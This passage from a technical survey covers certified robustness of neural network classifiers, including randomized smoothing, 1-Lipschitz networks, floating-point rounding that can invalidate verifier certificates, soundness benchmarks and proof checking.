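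SortNet is one of these 1-Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy is 40.39%, 4.55 points above AD-CERT's, and its standard accuracy is slightly higher. Its certified accuracy is about nine points below the best ReLU network's at 2/255, and more than twelve points below on TinyImageNet. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255. The SortNet comparison is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because the networks differ in both architecture and training method.

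A network can also be 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, which measures straight-line distance. Weight matrices that preserve lengths are 1-Lipschitz, and ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. For such a network, a margin above √2 · R proves robustness to every input change of Euclidean length up to R. De Palma describes Lipschitz methods and randomized smoothing as most effective in this norm.

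### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input, which should not be confused with smoothing a training loss by adding noise to the weights. It turns any classifier into a new one that returns the class the original chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If that class has a probability of at least p > ½, the new classifier's answer is the same for every change of Euclidean length below

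R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The exact probability is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical procedure for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, which uses 100 noisy copies of an image to pick the class and 10,000 more to estimate p, with an error probability of 0.1%. A certificate at R = 0.25 requires p to be at least 0.841. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same class, the lower limit on p is about 0.9993, so the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 0.80.

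Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks much too large for bound propagation. But its guarantee is probabilistic, and up to about ten of every 10,000 certificates could be expected to be wrong. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

Euclidean and maximum-norm certificates are not directly comparable. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3072 · ε, or about 55ε. A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.25 therefore covers all maximum-norm changes only up to about 1.15/255. Covering the box at ε = 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, more than twice the largest that this procedure can certify. A certificate for that box covers all Euclidean changes only up to 0.031, but it also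 covers some changes to all pixels at once that are far outside the Euclidean ball of radius 0.25.

### What causes the gap

Loose bounds at verification time cannot explain low certified accuracy at 8/255. α,β-CROWN settled 98.66% of the test images for the competition's CNN-7, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points. At 2/255, better verifiers could help more, especially for the wide network.

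Loose bounds during training are a more plausible cause. The existence theorem doesn't rule this out for a CNN-7, because the network it guarantees can be any size. Weakening the interval term raises standard accuracy, which suggests the term prevents the network from learning useful features. But tighter relaxations brought only a small gain in Balauca and colleagues' test.

The training signal also affects accuracy. In De Palma's experiments at 2/255, adding a teacher to CC-IBP raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, with the same architecture and training images. The original method had therefore not reached the highest accuracy possible with that data and network size. At 8/255, the teacher raised standard accuracy by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the margin of error.

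Modest increases in width have not closed the gap either. At 8/255, the wide CNN-7 had slightly higher standard accuracy than the normal one and slightly lower certified accuracy, with almost the same number of timeouts. This comparison involves only one network of each width, and it can't rule out that vastly larger networks are needed, a possibility left open by the exponential lower bounds on the size of robust classifiers.

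There is less evidence on whether a lack of data limits certified accuracy. De Palma notes that 1-Lipschitz networks benefit from additional generated images, which suggests that the usual training sets are too small for them. *CTBENCH* found that certified networks share many mistakes, possibly because some images are hard for any robust classifier or because interval-based methods all fail in the same way. Measuring certified accuracy on the training images would help separate a lack of data from the other causes, because a network that lacks only data should do well on those images.

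Networks probably don't always have to lose accuracy to be certifiable. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT's standard accuracy was only 0.58 points below that of its adversarially trained teacher, and its accuracy under attack was slightly higher. An accurate classifier that is robust at ε = 8/255 exists for the images in CIFAR-10, but neither certified nor adversarial training finds one with a CNN-7. This suggests that robust classifiers are hard to learn and that certification makes the problem somewhat worse.

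## Floating-point arithmetic and tests of the verifiers

Most robustness certificates describe a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. The difference seems to matter little for ordinary test images and unaltered networks at the usual radii, but it can make certificates false for networks altered to produce large rounding errors. Verifiers have also issued false proofs because of programming mistakes, some of which were found only through a benchmark with known answers.

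### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format, the usual default in machine learning libraries, has 24 significant binary digits, and the 64-bit format has 53. After each addition or multiplication, the computer normally rounds the result to the nearest number in the format.

Because of this rounding, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic:

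(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 digits, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³ and the 1 disappears.

A neuron may add thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, the competition's file format for networks, doesn't specify the order.

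Rounding can also violate an assumption of interval analysis. The interval rule for activations requires a function that never decreases. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), meets this requirement over the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. At the larger input, the computer rounds the denominator up enough to lower the quotient.

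### An exact theorem for floating-point networks

Hwang and colleagues prove an interval universal approximation theorem for networks that compute in floating point. Let f be any function with d real inputs and one real output. Its rounded version f̂ takes floating-point inputs and returns the floating-point number nearest to the value of f. For every activation that meets some mild conditions:

There is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box in [−1, 1]^d are exactly the smallest and largest values of f̂ on that box.

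Interval analysis here uses the same rounding and the same order of addition as the network.

| | Theorem for real numbers | Theorem for floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Target functions | continuous | any function, after rounding |
| Error of the bounds | at most δ, for any δ > 0 | none |
| Identity activation | fails | works |
| Boxes that need correct bounds | infinitely many | finitely many |

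Exact bounds are possible because there are finitely many inputs. The 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers from −1 to 1, which form about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ intervals, and a large enough network can store the exact bounds for each. The target function doesn't have to be continuous, since no inputs lie between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

The theorem also removes the three-point limit on interval analysis. In one example, the point 0 has a positive label and the points −0.5 and 0.5 have negative labels. Applying the theorem to f(x) = 0.25 − |x| gives one floating-point network for which interval analysis certifies all three points at every radius below 0.25 that the format can represent.

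### How rounding creates exact steps

The proof for real numbers builds approximate steps from a squashable activation. In floating point, addition alone can produce exact ones. For x in [0, 1], consider this formula in 32-bit arithmetic:

s(x) = (x + 2²³) − 2²³

Between 2²³ and 2²⁴, the format contains only whole numbers. The computer therefore rounds x + 2²³ to 2²³ if x is at most 0.5, and to 2²³ + 1 if x is larger, so s(x) is either 0 or 1. The interval bounds are also exact. They are [0, 0] on [0, 0.5], [1, 1] on any interval above 0.5, and [0, 1] on an interval that contains inputs of both kinds. Over the real numbers, s(x) = x. The identity activation works in floating point because rounding can make a chain of "affine" layers non-affine.

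Hwang and colleagues turn this effect into a general construction:

1. A subnetwork maps every number up to a threshold η to η itself, and every larger number to the next floating-point number after η. Rounding errors merge the different inputs.
2. Another layer moves these two neighbours to inputs where the activation returns 0 and some nonzero value K. The result is an exact step of height K.
3. An affine layer placed in front moves the step to any chosen number in [−1, 1].
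4. As in the proof for real numbers, the network combines steps into indicators of boxes, and boxes into an indicator of the region where f̂ is at least v, for each floating-point value v.
5. The network adds these region indicators, weighting each by roughly the gap between v and the floating-point number before it. Rounding removes the small errors in the weights, so the total is exactly f̂(x).

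The slices are as thin as the format allows, and the network is far too large to use. Even with a single 32-bit input, the region for one value of v can require about 10¹⁸ boxes.

Rounding can both hinder and help the construction. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a running total that increases by 1 at a time stops at 2²⁴, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. With more than 2²⁴ inputs, the construction therefore has to build the indicator of a box in stages. The same effect is useful when combining boxes into a region, because it keeps the sum of a huge number of indicators from overflowing.

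The activation must meet three conditions:

- It returns exactly 0 at one input and a value of moderate size at another, and stays between these values in between.
- For some threshold η, its values up to η are all at most its value at η, and its values beyond η are all at least its value at the next number, which is larger. The reverse order also works.
- It doesn't rise or fall too steeply away from η, so its values stay finite.

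ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus qualify if the software rounds them correctly, meaning that it always returns the floating-point number nearest to the exact value. Not all standard mathematical libraries guarantee this. Some squashable activations fail the conditions, such as a function that is constant over the floating-point format's whole range and rises only beyond it.

### Two consequences of the theorem

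Suppose a classifier of floating-point inputs is robust on some set of inputs. Hwang and colleagues prove that some floating-point network makes the same predictions on that set, and that interval analysis certifies all of those predictions. Unlike the version for real numbers, this result doesn't require the classifier's scores to stay a positive distance from the class boundary, because the floating-point bounds have no error.

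The other consequence is that a program that uses only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants, with no loops or branches, can reproduce any program that always halts, takes finite numbers and returns finite or infinite ones. Its interval bounds are also exact. The proof uses networks with the identity activation, which perform only addition and multiplication. The result doesn't extend to infinite inputs, because these operations can't turn an infinite number into a finite one.

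Both results assume a fixed order of addition. If a compiler simplified s(x) to x, the step would disappear and any certificate that relied on it would no longer hold.

### Certificates that fail after rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate the guarantees of complete verifiers. They looked for inputs almost exactly ε from a class boundary, where a tiny numerical error changes the verifier's answer.

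In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether a less precise certifier is safer because it underestimates robustness, leaving a margin that could absorb rounding errors. The test used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that relies on the network's Lipschitz constant. This certifier works in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of soundness for real numbers.

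Murray found false certificates for all three of the original 32-bit models, but only at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the models' standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no counterexample for any certified test image. The outcome changed when Murray altered the models to have much larger rounding errors, at a cost of less than two percentage points of accuracy:

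| Altered model | Certified test images with a counterexample | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search could have missed some counterexamples, so these counts are lower bounds. A certifier based only on real arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered models from the originals, because its calculation leaves out rounding errors.

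*No Soundness in the Real World* reports four tests of ten verifier configurations on MNIST networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. In two tests, all ten configurations certified images that the network could misclassify on some hardware or software. Six did so in a third test and none in the fourth. In one of the two tests that every configuration failed, the misclassification did not occur in any of the eight environments tried.

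These failures required someone to manipulate the weights. Manino and colleagues found a milder discrepancy when they translated 208 competition instances with known counterexamples into C programs. For two of the instances, none of the counterexamples still worked.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Some false proofs have causes other than rounding. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, but the results later turned out to be unsound. No other tool had a counterexample to them, as was also the case with ACT's proofs in 2026.

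*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with 26 small networks and 206 instances that have known counterexamples. Strong attacks fail to find these counterexamples, so a verifier usually has to start its proof search. The benchmark also includes instances without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

Three of the four tested verifiers gave false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely verified 29 of the 206 false properties, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each falsely verified 10 when they split neurons. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could run the benchmark's transformers.

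α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that average-pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. When a network broke this assumption, the library silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers have since fixed the error. Because the two verifiers share this code, their agreement was weak evidence that either was right. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its interaction with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

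Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of SoundnessBench from the 2025 competition. Every instance in it has a counterexample, so any claimed proof points to a bug in the verifier.

Another way to test soundness is to verify the program that actually runs. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For nearly all of these programs, they determined in advance whether the program was safe. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic directly. On average, these tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no answer for the rest. Almost all the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, classified ten unsafe programs as safe. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they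 ran it unchanged.

### The competition's tolerance rule

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small amount, so a true property could be judged false. Suppose a network returns its input x unchanged, and the property is that the output stays below 1.00005 for x in [0, 1]. The property is true, but with an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴, x = 1.0001 would count as a counterexample.

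In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe how they run each submitted input in a fixed version of the ONNX software and check the output:

| Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| meets the conditions exactly | meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly | full points, and refutes rival proofs |
| meets the conditions exactly | misses them by at most 10⁻⁴ | full points, but doesn't refute rival proofs |

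The near misses keep their points because different programs can compute slightly different outputs for a valid counterexample close to a class boundary. Two tools can therefore still earn full points for opposite answers, but a near miss can no longer cause another tool's correct proof to be marked as an error. The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so the verdict on a very close case still depends on the software chosen for it.

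### Outward rounding

A verifier's calculations also contain rounding errors. The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval contains the exact real value. It also contains the network's floating-point output if the verifier uses the network's precision and order of addition.

If the order of addition is unknown, the guarantee fails. Suppose a verifier evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic. Every step is exact, so outward rounding changes nothing and the bounds are [1, 1]. A device that adds 1 to 2⁵³ first gets 0. To cover every order, the verifier would need to find an order that gives the smallest possible sum and another that gives the largest. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that simple rules, such as adding the terms in decreasing order, don't always find the smallest sum, and conjectures that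 finding the extreme orders is NP-hard.

Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the order of operations in the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which can avoid floating-point arithmetic altogether.

### The cost of covering rounding errors

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-number network and adds a separate allowance for rounding:

margin at x > L · ε + E

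E bounds how much rounding can change the comparison between classes, both at x and anywhere else in the ball. The method also checks that no calculation overflows. A looser L would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

The table compares certified accuracies with and without an allowance for 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The "measured" column shows Murray's results when a 64-bit run of the network gives tighter limits on the rounding error.

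| Dataset | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit, measured | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | – | – |
| EMNIST (handwriting), 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 0.00% |
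| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.00% |

GPUPoly certifies a box inside Murray's Euclidean ball, so the two methods' accuracies are not directly comparable, but the drop in accuracy within each method is informative. GPUPoly adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances grow from layer to layer, whereas Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final comparison.

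CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, not with ε. Its input vectors can be about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST with 62 classes, which uses the same architecture. Precision matters even more, since neither method loses any certificates with 64-bit numbers, while Murray's method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers.

According to Murray, many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV, assume real rather than floating-point arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

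### Proofs that another program can check

A mature verifier is too large and complex for anyone to prove its code correct in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers output their proofs, so that users need to trust only a much simpler proof checker.

The two-neuron margin g(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) has a short proof of this kind on [−1, 1]. Let m be the margin and y the output of ReLU(x). A counterexample would need m ≤ 0. The verifier splits on the neuron ReLU(2x − 1):

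- If the neuron is inactive, m − y = 0.4. But m ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, so m − y is at most 0.
- If the neuron is active, x is at least 0.5, so the other neuron is active too and m + x = 1.4. But m ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, so m + x is at most 1.

Both cases are impossible. A version of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every impossible case has a contradiction of this form. The proof records how to combine the equations, and the checker redoes the sums with exact fractions.

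Each split adds a case, so the proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Proofs also contain intermediate deductions, such as "the other neuron is active too". *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes the deductions that the final contradiction doesn't use, which saves memory and checking time.

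*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format. Carcara, an independent program, can check these proofs with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of them passed. PICID gave one unsound result, and the proof check identified the steps that could have caused it.

PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs don't cover the simplification Marabou does before its search. Carcara has no formal proof of correctness. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified proof checker for neural networks, but Isac and colleagues say that the only formally verified checker they know of lacks basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. Even a perfect checker would confirm a result only for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, unless the proof also modelled rounding.

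### Verifiers inside proof assistants

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks, interval analysis and CROWN-style bounds in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. TorchLean runs and verifies a network from the same definition, and the user can choose real numbers or an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic. It can also check bounds from an outside verifier against that definition.

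This approach guards against errors in converting a network from one program to another. For example, a certificate might be valid only under one rule for padding the edges of an image, while the deployed network uses another. The guarantee doesn't yet extend to the hardware because TorchLean's fast routines for graphics processors are unverified.

Murray proved the floating-point method's theory in Rocq, another proof assistant, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray checked it partly by comparing its real-number results with those of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. That older certifier needed tens of hours to bound the weight matrices of the CIFAR-10 model because it uses exact fractions. Murray's program, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, took 19.5 seconds.

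### Complexity with finite precision

A floating-point network has finitely many possible inputs, but usually far too many to check one by one. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying networks with finite-width fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete if the property is a bit-vector specification, a formula about the binary digits of the numbers. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe that it is larger than the hierarchy.

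For an ordinary robustness question in a fixed format, such as 32-bit numbers, deciding whether a counterexample exists is still in NP, because a counterexample is a short list of digits that one run of the network can check. If the hardware may add in any order, the order can be supplied with the counterexample. So unless NP equals PSPACE, the extra difficulty in the result of Alsmann and colleagues must come from what the specifications can express or how the problem encodes the arithmetic, not from rounding alone.
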